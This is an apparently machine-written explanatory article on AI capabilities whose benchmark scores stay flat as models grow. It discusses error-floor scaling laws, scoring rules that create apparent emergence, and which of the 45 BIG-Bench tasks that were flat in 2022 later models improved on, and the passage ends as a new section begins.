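# Capabilities that stay flat with scale and what they imply for forecasting

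## What it means for a capability to stay flat with scale

A capability stays flat with scale when larger AI models perform a task no better than smaller ones. Most capabilities, such as answering questions, writing code and describing pictures, improve as developers make models larger and train them on more data, often so regularly that researchers can extrapolate the improvement. Tasks on which scores barely move are difficult for forecasters, because the flat scores can reflect either a lasting limit of the method or a problem that researchers have not fixed yet.

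Counting is a standard example. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduces BedBench, a set of thirteen tasks about computer-generated 3D shapes, most of which are built from 10 to 15 unit blocks and shown from two opposite sides. The models tested included Qwen3.5, a family of vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text) from the Chinese company Alibaba. From the smallest version compared, with 0.8 billion parameters, to the 27-billion version, accuracy rose by 18 to 42 percentage points on six tasks, such as judging whether an object fits inside a container. On the other seven, including counting the blocks, it changed by at most 6.4 points. The models did even worse at counting the blocks of each colour. The 27-billion version got every colour right for 3.0% of objects. The best of all sixteen models tested, which included GPT-5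 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (older models by now), did so for 7.2%, and human volunteers for 93.3%.

### Scale, chance and loss

Scale means the resources that go into a model, and it has three axes. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training data is the amount of text and images, usually counted in tokens (word fragments or patches of an image). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The axes tend to grow together, but not always. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that the language model Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but used similar training compute.

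Even parameter count is an ambiguous measure of model size. One member of the Qwen3.5 family has 35 billion parameters but activates only about 3 billion for each token, a design called mixture of experts. It averaged 43.1% on BedBench, against 46.8% for the ordinary 27-billion-parameter version. Between these two models, the score therefore rises with active parameters but falls with total parameters. Vision-language models also combine a vision part with a language part, and the two need not grow at the same rate. In Qwen3.5 the vision part hardly changes between 9 and 27 billion parameters, so a flat result over that range is mostly evidence about enlarging the language part.

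The data axis also hides which cases the data cover, because it shows only the number of tokens. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count up to 49 stones in pictures of Go boards and up to 99 letters in text. It counted stones perfectly up to 49 but scored zero from 50 on, although it counted letters perfectly up to 99. A simple classifier applied to the output of the model's vision component still recovered the right number at 120 stones. Training on more boards with 49 stones or fewer would presumably not have changed these results.

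A scaling curve plots task performance against a measure of scale, usually on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies scale by the same factor. Qwen3.5's block counts stay flat over a roughly 34-fold increase in parameters.

Interpreting such a curve requires knowing the chance level, the score that guessing would earn, which depends on the test. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) used a spatial test with four options (chance 25%), a counting test with answers from 2 to 10 (11.1%) and a before-or-after test (50%). Models can also score below chance. On a four-option test of negation, OpenCLIP models, which match pictures to captions, scored between 11.5% and 13.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they tend to ignore the word "not" and so choose a wrong caption. When some answers are more common than others, uniform guessing can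 be too low a baseline. In BedBench, with the images removed, three models answered "3" to every question about how many floors of an object are visible and scored 43%.

Task scores are also different from training loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss falls smoothly with scale over many orders of magnitude, but accuracy may not. Wei and colleagues measured both on six language tasks and found that, among small models, loss on the correct answers improved while accuracy was still close to random. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance tracked pretraining loss linearly, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Claims that "scaling works"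 can be true of the same models as claims that it has stalled on some task, because the former often rest on loss and the latter nearly always rest on accuracy.

### A scaling law with a floor

Researchers condense a scaling curve into a formula. The simplest one that leaves room for a limit is

error = e + A/N^a

Here the error is the fraction of wrong answers, and N is a measure of scale, usually the number of parameters. The constants e, A and a are values that researchers fit to measured scores. The error floor e (not the number 2.718) is the error that would remain at unlimited N. A sets the size of the part that scale can remove. The exponent a sets how fast that part shrinks, with each doubling of N dividing it by 2^a.

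The best-known version, which Hoffmann and others fitted to the loss of language models in their 2022 Chinchilla work, adds a term of the same kind, B/D^b, for the number of training tokens D. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to the error rates of 26 vision-language models from the QwenVL and InternVL families, whose language parts have 1 to 72 billion parameters. It replaces D with the number of visual tokens, the pieces of an image that reach the language part. The second term therefore depends on how much visual input the model receives when it answers, rather than on scale in the sense used here.

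The median fitted exponent a was 0.59 for QwenVL and 0.19 for InternVL, counting only the fits that gave a usable estimate. Halving the removable error takes about three times as many parameters when a = 0.59 and about 38 times as many when a = 0.19. If a model gets 60% of questions wrong and the floor is zero, reducing its error to 10% takes a model about 21 times larger with the first exponent and about 12,000 times larger with the second. An error curve can therefore be flat in practice even when its floor is zero.

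Zhao and colleagues found a substantial floor (e of 0.20 or more) in a fifth of their fitted curves for perception tasks and a third of those for reasoning tasks. Over half of the curves in each group had a floor near zero. The researchers also tracked individual questions across each model series. In 30.7% of these records, the models averaged under 20% correct across all sizes and image resolutions, and the probability they gave to the right answer rose by only 0.014 from the quarter of configurations using the least compute to the quarter using the most.

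*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the floor on loss with the best loss that any model could reach, since text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. The floor on task error, e, is not guaranteed to be such a limit, because it reflects both mislabelled or ambiguous questions and whatever this particular way of training fails to teach, and a developer can change the training. This floor also depends on the rules of the test. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), the fitted floor on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, approached zero once models had about 100 attempts per problem. On the harder set MATH, it was near 0.45 even after 10,000 attempts.

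Estimates of the floor are fragile. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) reports fitting a floor formula to artificial curves whose true floor was exactly zero. The floor's estimated share ranged from 0.01 to 0.98, depending on how the curve bent. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes the same problem with real scores. The estimated maximum accuracy was plausible for three benchmarks (0.90 to 0.95) but probably wrong for two others (0.78 and 0.51), on which every observed model was still far from perfect. People most want to know the floor when models are still that far from perfect. A fitted e is best read as a description of the model sizes measured.

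### Five shapes

A scaling curve can take five basic shapes.

- Steady gain: the score rises throughout. Counting can look like this too. In *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a different counting test, InternVL3 went from 15.6% at 1 billion parameters to 77.2% at 8 billion.
- Plateau: over some stretch of scale the score does not improve, whether it sits at chance or at some other level short of success. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, scored 47.3% at 7 billion parameters and 48.9% at 13 billion on the counting test of Kamath and colleagues, far above chance and far from solved.
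- Emergence: the score stays near chance in smaller models and is clearly above it in larger ones, which is how Wei and colleagues used the word in 2022.
- Inverse scaling: the score gets worse as scale grows. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, found a set of economics questions on which the 4-billion version of Google's Gemma 3 beat the 27-billion version by 39.4 points.
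- U-shaped scaling: the score first falls and then rises. As Saxena and colleagues recount, Wei and others returned in 2023 to a collection of inverse-scaling tasks with a wider range of models, and many of the falling curves turned upwards.

The formula above can produce only the first two, since A/N^a never grows and never drops suddenly after a flat start. Anyone who fits it to the early part of an emergent curve will get a floor that does not exist. This could easily have happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Wei and colleagues recall that GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it at their largest sizes, up to about 5 × 10^23 operations of training compute. GPT-3's developers suspected the design of the model and proposed a different one. Then Google's PaLM, which has the same general design, rose above chance at 2.5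 × 10^24 operations. So the shape a curve seems to have depends on where the measurements stop, and calling part of a curve a plateau does not imply that the rest is flat.

A score that is already near its maximum also looks flat, but this is saturation, not a plateau in this sense. The 32-billion and 235-billion versions of Qwen3-VL, an earlier Alibaba family, both score between 93% and 95% on the counting benchmark CountBench, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), so there is little left to gain. The maximum is not always 100%. Human volunteers averaged 70.0% over BedBench's thirteen tasks, so a model that levels off at 70% on a hard task may be doing as well as people do, while one that levels off at 7% on the colour counts still has nearly all the possible gains left to make.

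### Across sizes and across years

"Models don't get better at this" can mean that the score is flat across models of different sizes in one family, released at about the same time, or that it is flat across successive leading models over the years. People conflate the two, but the evidence for them is quite different.

Comparing sizes within a family comes closer to isolating scale, because the members share a broad design and much of their training. Saxena and colleagues caution that some confounding remains, since the versions may still differ in their vision component, training data, or the way they process images. For example, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* says that the small versions were trained partly on answers from larger ones, a step known as distillation. A small model trained this way should lag the larger one by less than if it had been trained alone, which would flatten the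 curve for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of the task.

Between successive leading models, developers change scale along with the data, the training methods, how long a model reasons before answering and which tools it may use. A rise in performance over the years is therefore weak evidence that scale caused it. Flat performance over the years is more impressive than flat performance across model sizes, because all of these changes together failed to improve it.

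In dot counting, a larger model from the same family did no better, but a model from another developer did much better. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models on counting up to 60 black dots in a picture. Qwen3-VL got 52% right with 8 billion parameters and 48% with 32 billion. Gemini 3.7 Flash got all of them right, and in a longer test it stayed reliable up to about 150 dots, compared with 6 and 7 for the two Qwen models. Google has not published the model's size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is due to scale. On crowded photographs, the larger Qwen model scored 25% and the smaller 11%, so the plateau doesn't apply to counting in general.

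Kamath and colleagues' results include an improvement that model size can hardly explain. On their spatial test, five OpenCLIP models of different sizes all scored between 26.0% and 30.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Alibaba's first Qwen-VL scored 47.1% and its successor, Qwen2-VL, scored 98.3%, though both nominally have 7 billion parameters. Enlarging the OpenCLIP models did nothing, but anyone who concluded from this that the task was out of reach would have been badly wrong.

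### The forecasting question

A forecaster can't estimate how likely a task on a plateau today is to be solved by a given date without first defining "solved". Two forecasters who agree on every fact could otherwise give very different probabilities. In the BedBench experiments, brief extra training on 800 examples raised the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 3.0% to 68.6% on the colour counts. If specialised training is allowed, most of the gap to human accuracy has already closed. If the question concerns only general models as released, the best result in the same paper is 7.2%.

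The scaling formula contains no date, so using it to predict a capability at a given date requires a forecast of how fast N will grow. The formula also assumes that developers will keep building the same kind of model from the same kind of data. The colour counts changed when the training data did, and the spatial scores differed between two models of the same nominal size. A forecast for a given date must therefore include the chance of such changes, which forecasters can estimate from how many earlier plateaus ended, how soon, and why.

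## What a flat curve can hide: scoring rules, averages and slow decline

Before counting how many plateaus have ended, a forecaster has to know which flat curves were real plateaus. A score can stay flat while the models improve, either because the scoring rule gives no credit for the improvement or because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. The opposite mistake is also easy to make, because over the model sizes measured so far, a curve that has levelled off for good can look the same as one that is still falling slowly.

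### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the test counts only a fully correct result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p^20.

| p | Steps right on average, out of 20 | Probability of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.000001 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 0.0008 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.12 |
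| 0.99 | 19.8 | 0.82 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model gains six correct steps on average, but its score only goes from zero to 1%. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the model gains fewer than two steps, but its score rises by 70 points. A plot of the last column against model size would show a long flat stretch and then a jump, even if p rose steadily.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported emergent abilities arise in this way. Their model starts from the loss per token, which is −log p. It follows that p = exp(−loss), and that the chance of getting all k tokens of an answer right is roughly

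accuracy ≈ exp(−k × loss)

The loss per token may fall smoothly as a power of the parameter count, but accuracy on answers of k tokens stays close to zero until k × loss falls to about 3, where accuracy reaches 5%. Longer answers therefore have longer flat stretches. The expected number of wrong tokens has no flat start. It is about k × (1 − p), where p is the probability of getting each token right.

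The researchers tested this on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed near zero and then jumped. Scores for the same outputs improved smoothly under token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer.

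The size of the test also matters. At p = 0.7, a model completes the 20-step task about once in 1,250 attempts, so it would most likely score zero on a test with 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every model in the family scored above chance, even by exact match. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts, even though the formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which the researchers concede is false.

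They also examined published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks from many contributors. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled there by hand appeared under two scoring rules, exact string match and multiple-choice grade (1 if the right option gets the highest probability, otherwise 0). This is weaker evidence if BIG-Bench uses those two rules often, because a common rule would account for many jumps even if it didn't cause them. They ran a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models. On tasks where LaMDA's score jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

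Finally, they produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, gives the general form. If a model has a continuous score Z and the benchmark reports the probability that Z exceeds a threshold, smooth progress in Z can look like a sudden jump. For example, if Z follows a bell curve whose mean starts three standard deviations below the threshold and rises one standard deviation at a time, the benchmark reports 0.1%, 2%, 16% and 50%.

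These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a flat stretch, but not that it created any particular one. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some abilities of language models may really appear abruptly.

### Earlier objections and the problem of wrong options

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and thought it incomplete. They compared loss with accuracy on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's accuracy had jumped. Three tasks required written answers, such as unscrambling a word, and three were multiple choice. Up to about 10^22 operations of training compute, or 27 billion parameters, loss improved while accuracy did not, but there was no straightforward way to predict from the loss curves the scale at which accuracy would rise.

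They also objected that on three tasks with written answers, the jump remained under scores that give partial credit for similarity to a reference answer, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT. They added that many jumps occurred on classification tasks, where answers are too short for errors to accumulate.

The partial-credit evidence is weaker than it looks, because Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU and ROUGE can themselves be sharp. BLEU takes a geometric mean of the shares of matching runs of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word run scores zero however many of its words are right. Their analysis does not cover BLEURT, which uses a trained model to grade the text. The complaint about prediction has held up better, and it matters more to a forecaster. A falling loss is a reason to expect that a flat stretch in the score may end, but it doesn't show when.

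On classification tasks, the score also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and splits the other 0.6 evenly among three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' scores tracked training compute.

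On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The researchers then divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the listed options, which made the score depend on the wrong options too, and only 40% of questions still had a correlation that high. The correlation was weaker still for accuracy, and using the Brier score did not restore it. Changes in the probabilities of wrong options do not average out over many questions, because a wrong option affects accuracy only when its probability is high enough to rival the right answer's.

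Loss on the right answer can fall without any progress on the task. In the 2022 experiments, Wei and colleagues found that loss on the three multiple-choice tasks fell for wrong answers as well as right ones, and that the two losses diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. A model that learns what answers to a type of question look like will give more probability to all the listed options without getting better at telling them apart.

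A test's answer format can also flatten a curve. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) describes a model with 1.6 billion parameters that was tested during training on the same exam questions in two formats. Its score rose steadily when it had to produce the answer itself, but not when it had to name the letter of the right option.

### Flat stretches that survive smooth scoring

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes the most detailed case that some flat stretches are real. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them repeatedly during training on twelve benchmarks. When they plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size, the points for all three sizes fell on a single curve for each benchmark, so a small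 model trained for longer performed like a larger one with the same loss.

On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects), a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and the school mathematics set GSM8K in English and Chinese. On these four, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The researchers also trained 28 smaller runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens, which stayed close to chance on all four. More training data was enough to end the flat stretch, although on a plot against parameters it would look like a limit of small models.

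The threshold on MMLU and C-Eval also appeared under smooth measures. The probability of the right option stayed at its chance level of 0.25 until the loss reached roughly the same value. The Brier score did improve earlier, as the scoring explanation predicts, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement is not a sign of skill. A model that answers "A" with complete certainty to every four-option question has a Brier score of 0 when A is right and 2 otherwise, which averages 1.5 if each letter is right equally often. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. The score can therefore fall from 1.5 to 0.75 without the model learning anything about the questions, and only values below 0.75 are evidence of knowledge.

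They suspect that the same thing happened in the LaMDA test. If the published scores were averages over the options, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks shown. This is a plausible guess about another team's calculations. It doesn't affect the arithmetic results, because those rely on token edit distance.

Du and colleagues have some evidence that the answer format doesn't cause the thresholds. Like MMLU, the reading test RACE consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, but scores on RACE rose from the start. They attribute the difference to MMLU being harder, because it requires outside knowledge while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

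It is less clear how far the result carries over to other models. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports that, in a much smaller setting, models of different sizes began to recall parts of earlier sequences at the same loss, about 0.065 for one part of the task and a little over 0.1 for another. But *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models beat larger ones on C-Eval at equal loss. On GSM8K, models with equal loss also scored differently depending on how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) changed during the run. The link between loss and performance is weaker still across developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. Ranking the models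 by loss on general web text gave an average correlation of only 0.36 with the true ranking, where 1 would mean the same order.

So the loss value of 2.2 applies only to one training recipe. Du and colleagues warn that loss also depends on the training text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. A forecaster therefore can't tell which abilities another model has from its loss alone.

Researchers have also found abrupt changes by following single models through training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models' output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous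 scores, in losses on single examples and in models' internal representations. Much of this evidence comes from changes within one model during training, so it makes abrupt gains between model sizes more believable but doesn't show that they are common.

### Gains and losses that cancel

A continuous score is still an average over questions. If scaling up a model raises its score from 40% to 50% on half of a test and lowers it from 20% to 10% on the other half, the overall score stays at 30%.

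Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a pattern of this kind in six multiple-choice tasks on which performance had jumped with scale. They tested 56 models and scored each answer as −(1 − q)², where q is the probability a model gave the right option, divided by the total it gave all the options. This score is 0 for a perfect answer and about −0.56 for uniform guessing among four options. It doesn't depend on how a model spreads the rest of the probability over the wrong options, so it avoids the problem with the Brier score.

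For each task, they averaged the scores of models below the emergence threshold on each question and used those averages to group the questions by difficulty. Scores on the hardest questions followed a U shape, falling and then rising as training compute increased. Scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again for good. The two trends roughly offset each other among the smaller models, so the overall score barely changed. It began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easiest questions started rising again.

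One of the hard MMLU questions asks which way heat does not flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 operations gave the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four options. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't" in the question. Learning the physics therefore lowers a model's score on this question if the model still ignores the negation. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which error rises as models become large enough to fit noise in their training data, then falls again as they grow.

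The sorting could also produce part of the pattern. If confidence grows with compute among the smaller models, questions that the more confident models happened to get wrong will land in the hard group, and scores in that group will fall with compute simply because of how the questions were sorted. The heat question suggests that sorting does not explain the whole pattern, but a cleaner test would be to sort the questions with one set of models and plot the scores of another.

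Three of the tasks are also relevant to the dispute about scoring. The jump in Persian question answering, one of the examples Wei and colleagues gave in 2022, became a smooth rise under the continuous score, but the jumps on MMLU and arithmetic remained sharp. The scoring rule therefore explains the jump in Persian question answering and, at most, part of the other two.

To forecast from the two trends, Wu and Lo divided the questions into three groups and, using only models below the threshold, fitted one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group. They extended both curves to larger compute and averaged them. They then converted the average into a predicted accuracy, using a linear relation between their score and accuracy that they had also fitted on the smaller models. On MMLU, this method predicted the later rise in accuracy, while an S-shaped curve fitted directly to overall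 accuracy did not.

This is encouraging, but the forecasters had the benefit of hindsight. They located the threshold by looking at where accuracy had risen sharply, and they chose the type of curve for each group to fit shapes they had already seen (a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions, a quadratic for hard ones). On MMLU, the fitted curve was too high for the easy group and too low for the hard group, and the errors partly cancelled. Accuracy had jumped on all three tasks tested, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often the method would predict a jump that doesn't happen.

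Xu and colleagues, at ByteDance, grouped questions differently, by how their success rates changed with scale. They had a series of small models answer each question 100 times, then extrapolated each group separately. Their forecasts for a model with 70 billion parameters had an average error of 1.55% across eight benchmarks. Part of this accuracy comes from setting aside groups whose scores hardly grow among the small models. The method forecasts only the other groups and uses those forecasts to estimate the full benchmark score. The low error is therefore good evidence that overall benchmark scores are predictable, but it tells us very little about the flat questions inside them.

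Training loss is an average too, usually over many kinds of text. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for splitting the change in loss during training into contributions from groups of similar examples. They found groups on which a model improved abruptly while the overall loss fell smoothly, both in a synthetic arithmetic task and in ordinary English text. Parts of the data can therefore behave differently from a smooth overall loss or a flat overall score.

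### A floor or a slow decline

Suppose now that the scoring is fine and all the questions behave alike. A forecaster still has to decide whether an error curve that is levelling off will stop. Consider two invented curves, with N in billions of parameters:

- with a floor: error = 0.30 + 0.25/N^0.5
- without a floor: error = 0.55/N^0.12

| N (billions of parameters) | With a floor | Without a floor |
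|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 72 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The curves agree at 1 and 72 billion parameters and never differ by much more than four percentage points in between. On a test with 100 questions, the standard error of a score in the middle of this range is about five points, so chance could hide the difference. With 1,000 questions it is about 1.5 points, and a careful comparison at 8 billion parameters would favour one curve over the other. But real model families come in only a few sizes, and the models differ in more than parameter count. A forecaster also has to estimate the floor, the exponent and the multiplier rather than choose between two given formulas, and many combinations would fit four or five data points.

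Someone with a few noisy scores from models of up to 72 billion parameters could reasonably pick either curve. At 1,000 billion, the first predicts an error of 0.31 and the second 0.24. The first never goes below 0.30, while the second keeps falling toward zero, though each halving of the error takes about 320 times as many parameters. The difference might be a few points in a forecast for the next one or two generations of models, but the task can be solved by scaling only if the second curve is right.

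The ends of the range would give better evidence than the middle. Doubling the largest model from 72 to 144 billion parameters lowers the error by 0.9 points on the first curve and 2.6 on the second. The curves are then 1.8 points apart, and a test needs roughly 2,600 questions for that gap to equal two standard errors. A test with many more questions usually costs less than a much larger model, so this is one of the few cases where a forecaster can reduce uncertainty at a reasonable cost.

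The same uncertainty affects the argument about scoring rules. The illustrative loss law of Schaeffer and colleagues has no floor: loss falls towards zero, p rises towards 1, and every exact-match score eventually approaches 100%, however long the answer. Du and colleagues use a law with a floor. If loss can never fall below L∞, a model reaches an ability with loss threshold η only at sizes of at least

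N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

where N₀ and α are fitted constants. The required size grows without limit as η approaches L∞, and if η lies below L∞, no size is enough. A small floor can also matter a great deal for long answers. If the loss on each answer token could never fall below 0.05, each token would be right at most 95% of the time, and a 20-token answer at most 37% of the time under the independence assumption.

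Xu and colleagues include such a ceiling in the formula that they fit to each group of questions:

accuracy = g + (1 − g) × exp(−aC^(−b) − c)

Here C is training compute, g is the score from guessing, a and b control how accuracy grows, and c sets the ceiling. At unlimited compute, accuracy covers a fraction exp(−c) of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. The researchers discard groups of questions with a fitted c of 1 or more, whose ceiling is less than 37% of that distance, because they don't trust extrapolations for them. But these are the groups for which a forecaster would most like to know whether the ceiling is real.

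### What a true plateau would look like

A true plateau would show no improvement in loss, in partial credit or in any subgroup of questions. Wei and colleagues described the first condition in 2022, writing that if loss does not improve over the range where accuracy is at chance, the models are not getting better at the task. None of their six tasks met this condition, but accuracy on all six had already jumped by then. For a forecaster, the more interesting candidates for a true plateau are tasks that are still flat, such as the dozens in BIG-Bench on which even the largest models of 2022 scored near chance.

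The loss should compare right answers with wrong ones, because a model's loss can fall on right and wrong answers at once. Partial credit should rise in proportion to the number of correct steps, as it does with token edit distance. For hard reasoning problems, where small models can all score about the same, Patel and colleagues offer a newer kind of partial credit, in which they give a model an expert's solution and record how well it predicts each next token. A weighted combination of such measures ranked their 18 reasoning models with an average correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks held out from the fitting. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the right steps well when given the solution so far, and if larger models predict them better, they are improving even though their scores are flat.

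Anyone who divides a test in enough ways will find some group that improves by chance, so a gain in one group counts only if it recurs on new questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends grouping questions by difficulty, varying the prompts, and looking inside the model for signs of progress that come before any visible gain. The Go-board experiment by Pang and colleagues shows why looking inside the model is useful, because the output of its vision component contained the correct counts even when its answers were wrong.

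Few published plateaus have passed all of these tests. Of those already described, the plateau on the vision-language questions that Zhao and colleagues tracked comes closest, because the probability of the right answer, a continuous measure, hardly rose with compute. But that result is an average over many questions, so a rise on some could have offset a fall on others.

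## The 45 language tasks that were flat in 2022 and what later models did on them

In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed 45 BIG-Bench tasks on which no language model in their survey did better than chance. They published the list before anyone knew how later models would perform, so hindsight could not have influenced their choice of tasks. The list therefore works as a natural experiment on how plateaus end, though researchers have followed up some kinds of task much more than others.

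### How they sorted the tasks

Two of the paper's authors sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, based on the results. Scores rose smoothly with scale on 58 tasks. They stayed near chance on 25 tasks until one of the larger GPT-3 or LaMDA models, and on another 42 until PaLM. Scores were flat on 45 tasks, and the remaining 40 tasks fitted none of these groups. The two authors set no numerical cutoff for "near chance" because any cutoff would also have been subjective, but they agreed on every task they labelled emergent.

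Scores on all 45 tasks stayed at chance as models grew. On another 27, scores were above chance but did not rise with scale, so these were also plateaus in the wider sense. Scores on one of them, closing a sequence of brackets correctly, had risen by 2023, when *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reported about 95% for Google's PaLM 2-L.

Grouped by what they ask for, the 45 tasks are:

| Kind of task | Number | Tasks |
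|---|---|---|
| Pictures, grids and symbols written as text | 6 | the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus; CIFAR-10 photographs; colours; digits and Japanese characters drawn with keyboard characters; symbol interpretation |
| Puzzles and games | 8 | checkmate in one; minute mysteries; navigate; sudoku; a text navigation game; tracking shuffled objects; twenty questions; web of lies |
| Mathematics and formal logic | 7 | Chinese remainder theorem; formal fallacies; key-value maps; mathematical induction; multistep arithmetic; roots, optimization and games; word problems on sets and graphs |
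| Writing code and changing text | 7 | cycled letters; program synthesis; a Python programming challenge; two sets of database queries; simple text editing; changing tense |
| Judging passages of text | 12 | authorship; common-sense statements; condescension; dialogue in plays; discourse markers; explanations of pronouns; paragraph breaks; presuppositions; real or fake text; topical chat; translation errors; Wikipedia edits |
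| Other languages, values and self-description | 5 | Kannada; language games; misconceptions in Russian; helpfulness and honesty; self-awareness |

BIG-Bench's contributors also gave each task keywords. Of the 13 tasks with the keyword "visual reasoning", 8 were flat, compared with about a quarter of tasks that fitted one of the main groups. Wei and colleagues were not surprised, since these models were not designed to handle images. Tasks involving code, long inputs, repeated interaction or many steps were also often flat.

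At least one task on the list, cycled letters, improved with scale in another test. The task is to recover a word such as "inevitably" from "lyinevitab". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, includes almost the same exercise. The largest GPT-3 got 3.7% right with no examples in the prompt, 21.7% with one and 37.9% with 100. With 100 examples, accuracy grew fairly smoothly with model size. A single example lifted GPT-3 well above chance, so the flat BIG-Bench result probably had something to do with the choice of words or the format of the prompt.

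### Word in Context, where more scale was enough

Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Performance on it had been flat, but PaLM had already ended that plateau when Wei and colleagues were writing, so it is not one of the 45. They use it as a precedent for expecting later models to improve on some of the 45 as well.

Guessing scores 50%. In 2020 the largest GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations, scored 49.4% on the official test set with several examples in its prompt. Its developers suspected that it did badly because it reads text only from left to right, or learns by predicting the next token rather than by filling in gaps. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions, a natural idea for a task that involves comparing two sentences.

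PaLM has both of these features, but its 62-billion-parameter version, trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations, was still at chance when given one example. The 540-billion-parameter version, trained with almost nine times as much compute, beat chance. Both versions trained on 780 billion tokens and differed in parameters and the compute these require, which makes the result unusually clean evidence that scale alone ended a plateau.

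Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, though. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with nearly as many parameters as the largest PaLM that scored only 51.3% with one example. It reached 58.5% with more examples, so the plateau also depended on the prompt. (GPT-3 had scored about 55% with several examples on the development questions, but this slight advantage disappeared on the official test set.)

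Changing the model's design, as the GPT-3 developers suggested, may well have worked too, but it would have been a mistake to assume that nothing else would. A system built on T5, a Google model that reads its input in both directions and learns by filling in gaps, scored 77.9% after training on the task itself. That training makes it impossible to tell how much the design contributed.

### Plateaus that ended without more compute

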